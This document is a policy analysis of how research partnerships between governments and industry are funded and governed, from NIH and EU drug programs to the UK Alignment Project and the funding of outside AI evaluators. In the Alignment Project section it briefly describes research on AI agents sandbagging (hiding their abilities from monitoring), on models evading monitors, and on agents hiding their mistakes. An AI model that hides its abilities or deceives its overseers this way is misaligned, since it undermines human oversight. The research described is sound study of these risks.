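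The changes would have given NIH less protection against a donor like the NFL. NIH said it would consider the size of a gift and whether the donor might expect something in return, which could help it refuse a risky donation. But its response did not require donors to pay in advance or forbid them to withdraw after a selection they disliked.

NIH faced a similar decision about opioids in the same year. In April 2018 it launched the HEAL Initiative, a research program on pain and opioid addiction, and planned to develop treatments with drug companies. According to the lecture abstract *Maintaining trustworthiness in NIH public-private partnerships*, several prospective partners made opioids, and state attorneys general were suing them for allegedly promoting the opioid crisis. CrossFit's *NIH Maintains Murky Opioid Partnerships Despite Law, Policy, and Scandals* quotes a recommendation by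 NIH's advisory committee that the agency take no money from companies involved in such lawsuits.

Collins replied that the crisis was too big for any one sector and that drug companies should contribute, according to BioCentury's *Collins responds to criticism of HEAL Initiative*. NIH then decided to use only public funds for the partnership. This went further than the committee's recommendation because it also ruled out cash from companies that faced no lawsuits.

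The companies could still contribute in kind. BioCentury's *NIH details plan for HEAL Initiative* (2018) describes a plan in which they would offer possible treatments through a partnership with the foundation and the Food and Drug Administration, and NIH would test the most promising ones in its own clinical trial network. In March 2019, NIH also set up a committee to advise the initiative that included patient representatives and experts in bioethics and in drug and medical device development.

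NIH refused cash from companies, so no company could threaten to stop paying for a trial if it disliked the researcher. Companies could still influence which treatments got tested by withholding promising drugs. The government could afford to pay for the trials itself, but it could not easily have replaced the drugs.

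## Drug research partnerships in the United States and Europe

In its opioid program, NIH refused drug companies' cash but still needed their drugs. Two larger partnerships also depend on companies for more than money: the Accelerating Medicines Partnership in the United States and the European Union's Innovative Medicines Initiative, which the Innovative Health Initiative replaced in 2021. Neither has had a scandal like the alcohol trial, but the companies' share of the cost is hard to measure because they contribute much of it as staff time, samples and data, and set the value of these contributions themselves.

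### The Accelerating Medicines Partnership

NIH started the American partnership in February 2014 with 10 drug companies and eight nonprofits. The partners wanted to find biological targets for new drugs and biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that the pilot projects had $230 million for three to five years. By September 2024 the partnership had 10 projects, 34 company partners and a total investment of $834 million, according to the Foundation for the NIH (FNIH, 2024).

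The partners wrote the research plans together, so the companies have a say in the topics. The foundation manages the partnership, and its rules leave the choice of grantees to NIH. The partners agreed at the start to share the data and analyses publicly with other biomedical researchers, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *NIH, Sponsors, Non-Profits Form Accelerating Medicines Partnership* (2014). This limits patents, since an inventor generally can't patent something already public. A company can still patent a drug it develops from the shared findings.

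As with SRC's work on chips, the companies have little reason to want a false result, because it could lead them to spend years on a drug that cannot work.

The shares contributed by NIH and industry depend on whether in-kind contributions count. When the partnership began, Managed Healthcare Executive reported that NIH would put $67.6 million into the Alzheimer's research and industry $61.9 million. NIH's funding table split the industry figure into $21.9 million in funding and $40 million in kind. The companies were therefore providing 24% of the money, or 47% of the total if their in-kind contributions were worth the full $40 million. For diabetes, the two percentages were closer, at 41% and 47%.

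### Who decides in the European program

The European program has had three phases. In each, the EU pays in cash, and companies and other partners have to match its contribution. The figures below come from the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025).

| Phase | Target for each side | EU cash by end of 2024 | Private contributions by end of 2024 | Part of these in cash |
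|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative Medicines Initiative (from 2007) | €1,000 million | €938 million | €859 million | €22 million |
| Its second phase, IMI2 (from 2014) | €1,638 million | €1,212 million | €1,428 million | €41 million |
| Innovative Health Initiative (from 2021) | €1,200 million | €167 million | €63 million | €4 million |

The companies contributed almost entirely in kind. In IMI2, EU money went to universities, smaller companies and patient groups, and the large drug companies received none, as the program official Hadjiyaingou explained in a presentation.

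The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/2085* (2021), the current program's founding law, has a governing board adopt the research agenda and the content of calls for proposals. The European Commission has half the votes, and four trade associations of health companies have 12.5% each. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs 75% of the votes, so the Commission needs the support of at least two associations, and the associations can't pass anything without the Commission. A panel of scientists, officials, industry representatives and others involved in health care only advises on the draft calls.

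Research teams compete for grants, but companies have not always had to compete for places in projects. EFPIA (2018), the European drug industry's trade association, recruited companies from other industries by promising them "guaranteed participation" in projects and a chance to shape the program's strategies to their "core activity and pipelines". For the new program, EFPIA again offered companies a chance to shape strategies but no longer promised guaranteed participation. Open competition is the default under the 2021 regulation, although a call can require particular companies to take part if the program gives a reason.

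Opening up the competition may have reduced the number of high-quality proposals. The program told the auditors that it received fewer in 2022 because of changes in EU rules and more single-stage calls, in which teams submit a full proposal at once. The program had to carry about €72 million of unused funds from its 2023 budget into 2024.

The program has to publish information about results in a common EU database. Participants in EU research generally own what they invent, so a company can patent its own discoveries. But if it develops a product from a clinical study in one of the program's projects, it must make the product "affordable, available and accessible to the public at fair and reasonable conditions". The regulation sets no price or formula for deciding what is fair and reasonable, though a call for proposals can add more specific obligations.

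### What a company's contribution is worth

Under guidelines from the Innovative Medicines Initiative (2018), a company in IMI2 valued its contribution using its usual accounting methods, and the EU's normal rules on which costs a grantee may claim did not apply. The company could count salaries, overheads, samples, compounds, subcontractors and staff time spent on the program's advisory groups. It could also count costs that someone else had covered. In one example in the guidelines, outside donors pay for a company's clinical study and the company reports the cost as its own contribution.

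An independent auditor had to certify the figures, but the company chose the auditor and could use its regular one. EFPIA says the program's office also examined the reports and made on-the-spot checks. These checks can catch invented costs, but they can't show how much the contribution was worth to the research.

Suppose the EU gives three universities €5 million to look for early signs of kidney disease in blood. A drug company joins the project and reports €5 million of its own:

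- €3 million for 20 person-years of its scientists' time, at €150,000 a year
- €1.5 million for collecting blood samples in a clinical trial
- €0.5 million in cash for one of the universities

Each side officially pays half, but the company's share is smaller excluding what it would have spent without the project. That spending includes €60,000 a year per scientist for overhead, such as buildings and management. It also includes the trial, which the company had planned before the project existed, and the samples, which it would have collected for its own purposes.

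| What counts | Company's contribution | Company's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the company's report | €5.0 million | 50% |
| The same without staff overheads | €3.8 million | 43% |
| Without overheads or samples | €2.3 million | 32% |
| Cash only | €0.5 million | 9% |

In the current program, companies and other contributing partners normally have to supply at least 45% of a project's costs. This project would meet that minimum under the calculation in the first row but not the one in the second, which could decide whether it goes ahead.

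The company's books can also understate the value of what it gives. If the universities would have needed a €6 million trial of their own to get the same samples, the company's contribution is worth €8.3 million to them, or 62% of the total, even without overheads. The Innovative Health Initiative similarly says in its annual report summary for 2024 that its results would be "significantly thinner and less impressive" if companies gave only cash. That is plausible, because universities can't easily buy a drug company's unpublished data or the time of the chemists who made a compound.

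### Tighter rules for projects and looser ones outside them

Companies in the current program have to follow the EU's normal cost rules for work inside a project. According to slides from the Innovative Health Initiative (2024), they should declare actual staff costs or their usual averages, and leave overheads out of those averages to avoid counting them twice.

However, companies can now also count "additional activities", which support the program's goals but receive no EU money. The Innovative Health Initiative's *IHI JU Guidelines for in-kind contribution to additional activities (IKAA)* (2022) gives examples, such as the cost of developing a radiation therapy device that the project later uses, running the company's own clinical trial whose data help to check the project's results, or holding a symposium. Companies value these activities by their own accounting methods and appoint their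 own auditors, and the regulation forbids the program or any other EU body to audit the costs. The program can check the valuation method only if the auditor's certificate leaves uncertainty. It doesn't publish the names of companies whose activities support the program as a whole.

Additional activities can make up no more than 40% of companies' in-kind contributions to the program. The European Court of Auditors found that companies had so far contributed mainly to the funded projects, and considered those contributions effective because the projects had won a competition. In the EU's aviation research program, by contrast, additional activities outside the research program accounted for €481 million of the €576 million that companies had reported under the current rules by the end of 2024. The auditors warned that activities not chosen by competition may do less for a program's objectives.

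The auditors gave the health program clean opinions on its 2024 accounts, revenue and payments. In a sample of four payments, they found one with a financial error, caused by miscalculated staff costs and wrong exchange rates. The program estimated that errors affected 3.6% of IMI2 spending, or 1.8% after corrections. These audits are reassuring about how the program handled public money, but they provide little evidence about whether a company's samples were worth what it reported.

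### The dispute over priorities

The main public criticism of the program has been about its choice of topics. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *More private than public* (2020) that the program subsidized research strategies that drug companies already had. The group compared the program's topics with the World Health Organization's list of priorities and called the program's investment in Ebola "very little, very late". Fierce Biotech reported that the group and another nonprofit, Global Health Advocates, accused the program of "extremely dubious priorities" and of failing to invest in areas that urgently needed public money, such as HIV/AIDS.

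In the industry's official reply, EFPIA called the report a "biased, misrepresentation" of the program. It pointed to more than 100 projects and to results such as 69 new drug targets, 35 of them validated. The program also counts an approved Ebola vaccine among its achievements. According to the program's annual report summary, the 2024 external evaluation described it as a "world-first" partnership in health research.

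These successes show that the research was productive, but the complaint that public money went where companies wanted it to go is still credible because of how the program matches contributions. EFPIA explains that if companies contribute €5 million in kind, the public partners receive a €5 million grant. A disease that no company expects to profit from will attract no contribution, so it will get no EU money through this program, even if nobody on the board opposes the research. Valuing in-kind contributions generously makes this worse, because each euro that a company actually spends then directs more public money.

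Another EU partnership, Global Health EDCTP3, has struggled to find matching money for research on neglected diseases that burden sub-Saharan Africa. It aims to raise €400 million from outside partners such as drug companies and philanthropists, but by the end of 2024 it had received €15.6 million, or 4% of that. A government that wants research on such diseases probably has to pay for most of it itself.

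The 2021 regulation deals with part of the criticism by allowing clinical studies only where they address an "unmet public health need" that significantly affects or threatens people in the EU. The definition is broad and covers any condition without a satisfactory diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Alzheimer's disease easily qualifies, even though a company that finds a good drug for it will make a great deal of money. A disease found mostly in poor countries might not qualify, because few people in Europe have it. The companies also keep half the votes on the board.

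### Computing credits and access to AI models

AI companies that support outside research can also contribute computing credits and access to their models, and set the value of these contributions themselves. The drug companies had to start their valuations from the costs in their accounts. If a cloud company instead reports its credits at the price it charges customers, it counts its profit margin as part of its contribution.

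Suppose a government puts $1 million into an alignment program and a cloud company adds computing credits with a list price of $1 million. If the computing costs the company $400,000 to supply, the company bears 29% of the total cost, although its share would appear to be half from the announcement. Its real cost could be even lower if the processors would otherwise have been idle, or close to the list price if it had to turn away paying customers.

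Access to a model is harder to value because the burden on the developer is a poor measure of the benefit to the researcher. Letting a researcher send a few thousand questions costs the developer very little, while white-box access can take up staff time and create security risks. In either case, a researcher who needs to examine a particular company's model can't get it anywhere else, just as the universities couldn't easily replace the drug company's samples.

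A joint program could avoid some of the confusion by listing cash and in-kind contributions separately, as NIH did. It could also describe the in-kind contributions in physical terms, such as hours on a specific processor, months of an engineer's time, or a level of access for a stated period, so that researchers could judge what the offer was worth to them.

The exact value of a company's contribution matters most when funding or votes depend on it. In the European program, the value a company reports helps to release public money, and the companies' combined half of the funding comes with half of the votes. A government that set its own budget and kept control of topics and selection could accept credits and model access without worrying much about their exact value, but it would still have to plan for the company withdrawing them.

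## The Alignment Project: AI companies and governments fund alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a joint grant program for alignment researchers outside the AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute money or computing, alongside governments, charities and investors. The institute has explained in some detail how it judges applications, but it has published much less about what the funders may do once a grant begins. It no longer expects to hold the second round it had promised for 2026.

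### Who contributed what

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists the first backers, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Canada's AI Safety Institute, the British public research funders UKRI and ARIA, and private groups such as Schmidt Sciences.

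Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 "very promising", but was £13 million to £17 million short of the money needed to fund them. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and three private groups joined the project. The new funding of £12 million was slightly below Irving's lower figure and raised the total to just over £27 million.

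The announcements put a figure on only a few of the contributions.

| Funder | Joined | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing, amount not given |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research charity CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to $1 million, for Canadian research |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million grant |
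| Microsoft | February 2026 | Amount not given |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2025 | Amount not given |

OpenAI therefore supplied about a fifth of the £27 million and nearly half of what the new partners added. The announcements don't break down the rest, so they don't show whether governments or companies paid more.

*Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) describes Amazon's credits as an addition to the original £15 million, which is the clearer way to report them.

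The £27 million fund was large for its field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of this research, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, which is about a third as much at the article's exchange rate.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Suppose that Ana Reyes, the fictional researcher who wants to know how often bookkeeping agents hide their mistakes, had applied in September 2025. Her topic would have been the first difficulty, because the institute wanted projects that "develop mitigations" for the risks of misaligned AI, and a plan only to count hidden mistakes would not have done that. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that they could also study new threats if the work was relevant and potentially useful. Reyes would probably have proposed a new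 method that included a measurement of current agents, as she did in Orrery's program.

The UK AI Security Institute had also published a long list of research questions, sorted by academic discipline. It invited applicants to look for more ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. This pointed every applicant to one funder's research interests, although the institute also welcomed projects that were on none of these lists.

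Reyes would then have filled out a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what she would deliver and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria for judging these forms: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team could do the work. Applications had to pass all five. The fourth includes how the research fits "industry or regulatory needs".

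The institute's "research sponsors" applied these criteria. Despite the name, they provide expertise, not money. If Reyes's form had made the shortlist, the institute would have assigned her a sponsor for three or four weeks to help improve the methods, the budget and the plan for handling risks. She would then have submitted a full proposal.

At that point the sponsor had to step back. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. UK AISI said sponsors were kept off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency to favor a proposal one has helped to write. Sponsors were also not allowed to tell applicants the result.

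The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted.

About 700 of the 740 or so rejections thus came at the first stage, when sponsors read a few hundred words about each project. The original timetable gave them one week for this, though the institute may not have expected so many forms. The separate panel could correct a sponsor who had become too fond of a proposal, but it could not reverse first-stage rejections because it never saw those proposals.

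This matters less than it would if company employees had done the first reading, because the sponsors worked for the institute, which had no product to protect. But a handful of government researchers with their own views about alignment decided which ideas received full consideration. Some of the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out may also have been good enough to fund, since the new partners' money did not quite cover the funding gap.

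### What a grantee signs

If Reyes won, her university would sign a funding agreement within two weeks. The institute's guidance describes the agreement but does not include its text, and says the terms are typically not negotiable. Much of what an applicant could learn about it in advance comes from the questions and answers.

Reyes's university would own whatever she invented. The Alignment Project would receive a free, worldwide license to use the invention and license it to others. The project is a coalition, and it is unclear from the published answer whether each funder holds the license or only the institute does. Either way, the license could let Anthropic or OpenAI use Reyes's method without paying for it, a modest benefit like the one Amazon had in the fairness program.

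The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the researcher reports on agreed milestones. With a £450,000 grant over 18 months, Reyes's university would spend about £25,000 each month before getting it back. A large university can easily wait for the money, but a nonprofit with two employees might struggle. The institute would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Paying in arrears also lets the funder stop at any time without losing much money. Reyes would face less risk if her milestones were tasks, such as testing 12 agents by June, than if they promised a working method, because she could complete the tasks whatever she found. If a project can't be completed, the institute holds a formal review, after which the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back.

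After the award, the sponsor monitors the work, typically through a monthly call, and the Alignment Project's own staff review the final report. The Health Effects Institute has a separate committee judge each finished study, while the Alignment Project's separate panel judges only the research plan. The panel helps UK AISI choose good proposals, but nobody independent of the Alignment Project has to examine the results, apart from the usual journal reviewers.

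UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* says that grants cover all eligible costs, including overheads. Researchers may not spend the money on lobbying, which the guidance defines to include attempts to influence legislation or regulation. Many governments attach this condition to grants, but it is in some tension with the project's selection criteria, which favor research that offers policymakers useful insights. Reyes could publish a finding that agents hide one error in nine, and could presumably explain it to a regulator who asked, but she would need other funding to campaign for a rule against hiding errors.

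The terms on publication are the weakest part. Several applicants asked whether they would need a funder's approval to publish, and one mentioned the number of funders involved. UK AISI answered that any restrictions would be decided on a "case-by-case basis", depending on the source of the money and the type of project. It advised applicants to clarify the requirements with the funder "before disseminating results".

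There may be good reasons to decide case by case. A paper on how a model evades its monitors could help someone build one that does, and a government security body might reasonably want the most dangerous details removed. The project also has a separate route for companies, in which private investors buy a share of the business. These investors may want to keep a start-up's findings secret from competitors.

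But neither reason applies to most university research, so the institute could have promised most university applicants that they would be free to publish, with a narrow exception for security. NSF required its fairness researchers to publish all their results promptly. The Semiconductor Research Corporation reviews papers before publication, but it at least tells applicants that it wants 60 days to do so. Applicants to the Alignment Project could not learn from the published terms who might review a paper before publication, how long the reviewers could delay it, or on what grounds they could object.

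### OpenAI's promise and the rule on scoring

OpenAI said its money does not influence selection because the grant would only increase the number of "already-vetted" projects that the institute could fund. It used an intermediary, Renaissance Philanthropy, to help administer the grant.

The dates support this. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI joined, and Irving's appeal shows that the institute had already picked out the best applications.

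However, UK AISI's application guidance would have allowed a funder to do more. Every member of the coalition could review proposals and score them by its own criteria, and final decisions would be based on "this review(s)". The questions and answers also state that "certain funders" may apply their own scoring methods.

The rule has some harmless uses. Canada's money was only for Canadian research, so someone had to check that projects qualified. An investor buying part of a start-up will ask whether it can make money. The rule probably exists because a coalition of governments, charities and investors could not agree on one set of criteria.

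The rule makes no exception for AI companies, though. If Reyes had proposed to test Anthropic's agents, Anthropic could have read the proposal and given it a low score without having to publish its reasons. Another funder could still have paid for the project. But UK AISI does not explain whether one funder's score affects only that funder's money or also the board's overall decision, which makes a big difference to how much influence a company could have.

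OpenAI's statement is consistent with the rule, since a company can decline to use a power it has. There is no evidence that any company used this one. But OpenAI's promise is a public statement about one grant, and the launch and expansion announcements contain no similar promise from Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft. Such a promise would have been more valuable from Anthropic and Amazon, which were in the coalition before applications opened. In the fairness program, NSF barred Amazon even from observing the review. The institute could have written the same protection into its guidance by limiting extra scoring to funders that do not build AI models.

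### Advisers with ties to funders and grantees

A board of seven experts advises the project. According to UK AISI, they "guide the direction and research focus". Several have ties to organizations with a stake in AI research:

- Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted when the project began. Kolter was therefore advising the project before OpenAI became a funder.
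- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants.
- Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which is not a funder but competes with three of them.
- Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, whose list of research ideas the institute recommended to applicants.

LawZero's website also has a page on Irving, *Geoffrey Irving*, which lists his job at the institute but not his role at LawZero or when that role began. Irving says he helped review the applications.

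None of this shows that anyone favored LawZero or treated OpenAI leniently. The advisers' published role is to guide the program's direction, and the institute does not describe them as choosing grants. Bengio is one of the best-known researchers in AI, and LawZero's application might well have succeeded under any rules. Alignment is a small field, so a program that excluded everyone with a connection would have few advisers.

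The usual approach is to let such people take part and publish rules for when they must withdraw. The institute's only published rule, in the UK AISI answers, is that conflicts of interest "will be considered" from the first stage onward. It does not define a conflict or describe what happens to someone who has one. The Alignment Project could adopt the Health Effects Institute's rule, which keeps reviewers out of discussions about their recent collaborators. After each round, it could also list which reviewers withdrew from which decisions.

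### What the grants pay for

The UK AI Security Institute says that the 60 projects come from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Of six examples, three are mainly theory, two develop methods and one tests a method. None of the six is described as testing a product that a funder now sells.

LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, since pursuing aims of its own might give it a reason to deceive. Another part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it.

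Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are working on an alternative to the algorithms that adjust a model during training. With today's algorithms, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. Their algorithm follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to reach each kind of solution. The project will test this at a larger scale and try to steer training toward more complex aligned solutions and away from simpler misaligned ones.

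Two more projects involve Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E). The department's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Benjamin Van Roy's project as a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads the other, which is about what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Both look mostly theoretical, though the second could lead to a practical method for collecting data.

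The remaining theory project has already produced a paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026). Economists use mechanism design to find rules that lead people with private information to act as the designer wants, as in a well-designed auction. The paper applies mechanism design to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown.

They start from the premise that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, an agent that can solve 90 out of 100 problems can choose to solve only 60, which researchers call sandbagging. An operator therefore has to make sure that strong agents don't gain by posing as weak ones, but doesn't have to worry about weak agents posing as strong ones.

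Suppose an operator watches high-scoring agents more closely. The extra monitoring lowers a strong agent's payoff by 5 units, while the harder work it would then get raises the payoff by 2. The agent loses 3 units by showing its ability, so it will hide that ability. If the operator adds a reward of 4 units for a high score, the agent gains 1 by being honest. Weak agents can't collect the reward because they can't reach the score.

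Bergemann and colleagues prove a general version of this and give a mathematical condition for which policies an operator can enforce this way. They also show when an operator can get several agents to comply by asking each what it believes about the others. The results apply to agents that respond to rewards as the theory assumes, and experiments are needed to find out how closely real models do. The paper, dated September 2026, is marked as preliminary.

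*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) came out in the same month, with funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and the final training that shapes its behavior. The paper cites recent work by OpenAI and Anthropic on using this stage to improve alignment. Of the six projects, it comes closest to evaluating the funders' own work, because it tests a method that two of them are developing and can show that the method fails.

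Even so, a company can use this kind of bad news, unlike a count of how often its current products deceive customers. The Alignment Project seems to have funded research on questions its funders mostly want answered truthfully, so it has not yet had to deal with a finding that hurt a funder's sales. Its vague publication terms are therefore less dangerous than they would be in a program that funded evaluations.

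### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, the UK government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The project's website still said this in the spring. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had replaced it with a notice that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute gave no reason in the notice, but it expected to offer other academic grants.

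The most likely explanation is that the people who ran the project were leaving. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a new nonprofit while continuing to advise the institute. The nonprofit was announced in June as Sequent, and has since become Resolution and received a $160 million grant. Its founders included Irving and two other members of the institute's alignment team, and more researchers from the team were joining them.

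Members of the institute's research staff had read every application, helped 101 applicants rewrite their proposals, and taken on the monthly calls with grantees. A program designed around close attention from experts is hard to repeat when several of those experts leave at once. Sequent acknowledged that a shortage of experienced researchers was holding back new organizations, and that Sequent might make the shortage worse.

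Limited funding could also have contributed. The first round needed a public appeal and a second group of funders to reach £27 million, and nobody had announced a comparable sum for another round. Neither explanation is confirmed, and both could be true.

Irving's reasons for leaving do not suggest that the companies had too much influence over the project. He had come to the institute from DeepMind believing that most of the technical safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI developer. He now called that "a bad take", because safety teams inside the companies try a fairly narrow range of strategies. Sequent added that its researchers "might need to yell" if they found only obstacles to alignment, and that this is easier from outside the companies.

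The 60 existing projects are not necessarily affected. The Alignment Project recommended that most grants last 6 to 24 months, so the longest could run into 2028. But some grantees will have lost the sponsor who helped shape their proposal, and none can count on a second grant from the same program. With no renewal to protect, grantees have one less reason to please the funders. They also have to look elsewhere for their next grant or job, and AI companies are among the places with the most of both.

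UK AISI's *Grants* describes another of the institute's funds, the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI security and has the same two stages, research sponsors and monthly payment in arrears as the Alignment Project. It also has a useful condition that the Alignment Project's five criteria lack, which is that the research should be work that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A joint program with this condition would be less likely to pay for research that its company funders were about to do themselves.

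The British government has meanwhile continued to work with the same companies on different terms. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the government was putting £100 million into a new laboratory, and that the two companies would contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access, but no cash. By stated value, the companies are supplying up to two-thirds of the total.

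## Who pays the outside evaluators of AI models

The Alignment Project mostly pays for methods that AI companies want. Outside evaluators are harder to fund because they judge a specific company's product, and an evaluator paid by that company has a reason to judge it favorably.

Evaluators funded by someone other than the developer still need the developer to give them access. If Orrery, the fictional maker of bookkeeping agents, refused to show Ana Reyes its records, a foundation's grant would not get her access to them. When the charitable funder Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to improve evaluation, it noted that outside evaluators already faced "significant access constraints".

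Researchers can test a public product without asking the company. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that no major developer gave outside evaluators comprehensive protection and that the companies' policies often discouraged their work.

### Foundations, employees and governments

The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The employees gave all of this money as unrestricted donations, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. As of November 3, 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations. It may charge a developer for one in future, but it would disclose the payment and require the developer to do so too.

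An AI company can't cancel its employees' donations to an evaluator, as it could cancel a fee. But employees often own shares in their company, so a damaging evaluation could make Transluce's donors poorer. The risk of donor influence also depends on the number of donors, which isn't in the policy. Transluce could ignore one annoyed donor out of 200 much more easily than one out of two.

The percentages may understate how much Transluce depends on people and companies with a stake in its findings. Transluce counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if that person worked for a developer at the time of the gift. Someone who left Anthropic in June with a large shareholding and donated in July would not count. The policy also defines funding as money, so the percentages probably leave out computing credits, which Transluce can accept from developers and discloses in the research that uses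 them.

METR has a stricter rule. It cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction, and it has not taken money from the companies. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. However, it uses "significant free tokens", meaning companies let it run their models without charge. As the cost of testing agents rises, this free access becomes a larger contribution and harder to replace with cash.

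METR seems to have tightened its rule on donations from AI company employees. The undated forum post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* said METR was open to these donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half its funding. METR's fundraising page, which it wrote after a major risk report in 2026, now repeats the full ban. The ban leaves METR with less money for hiring, which the same post said was already limited by fundraising while AI companies were offering "skyrocketing" pay. Transluce's approach brings in more money and leaves readers to decide whether 38% is too much.

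Large foundations can free an evaluator from relying on AI companies and their employees for money, though the evaluator may then depend heavily on one foundation. Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that the group, which tests AI models and tracks the industry, received $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving also gave it $600,000 for computing in July 2026. A researcher who criticizes an AI company has nothing to fear from such a donor unless the donor has a stake in the company.

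Governments run their own institutes and also pay for outside evaluation. METR helps the European AI Office assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and gets a small part of its income from the Office. Governments have their own interest in the results, as they do when they fund alignment research. NAAIMES (2026), a network in which nine countries and the European Union develop evaluation methods, calls outside evaluators crucial to "supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". It was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it changed its name and focus.

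Developers can also use commercial firms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, alongside METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A big consulting firm can afford to lose one client, which helps it stay independent, but it may hope to sell that client other services.

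### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies have also pooled their money. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four founders of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, announced the AI Safety Fund. The companies and charitable donors such as the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed more than $10 million, mainly to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. They chose a nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, to administer the grants.

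The fund had no government partner, so it was not a joint grant program, although three of the four companies later joined the Alignment Project. Pooling the companies' money makes a researcher less dependent on any one of them. But the companies share an interest in how the public sees AI, and unlike the Health Effects Institute, the fund had no regulator alongside them that could object if they avoided an awkward topic.

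The fund's purpose also made it easier for companies to support, because a new test can't embarrass a company until someone publishes its model's scores. Companies are more guarded about assessments of their own models. A report by the Frontier Model Forum describes how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their safety claims or add expertise they lack, with the company deciding when an assessment is appropriate.

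Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for a fund to pay for these assessments. The fund would need published rules on which methods assessors may use and what qualifies an independent assessor, such as a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses.

### The AEF-1 standard and the September letter

Evaluators have tried to agree on what independence requires. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. The group's standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to December 4, 2025.

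AEF-1 has three main requirements about money and conflicts of interest. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator financially or organizationally. The evaluator must publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. It must also disclose conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation, including whether its staff also work for the company or a direct competitor. Transluce wrote its policy to meet the second requirement, and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

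The standard leaves much of the judgment to the evaluator. METR tells its own staff to write down every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is demanding if they apply it honestly.

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, set out what would make such evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter has five conditions:

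- The evaluator keeps editorial control, has no other significant business with the company, and takes no payment that depends on its findings.
- Each company uses several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited review for sensitive information.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident of staying funded if they reach them.
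- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

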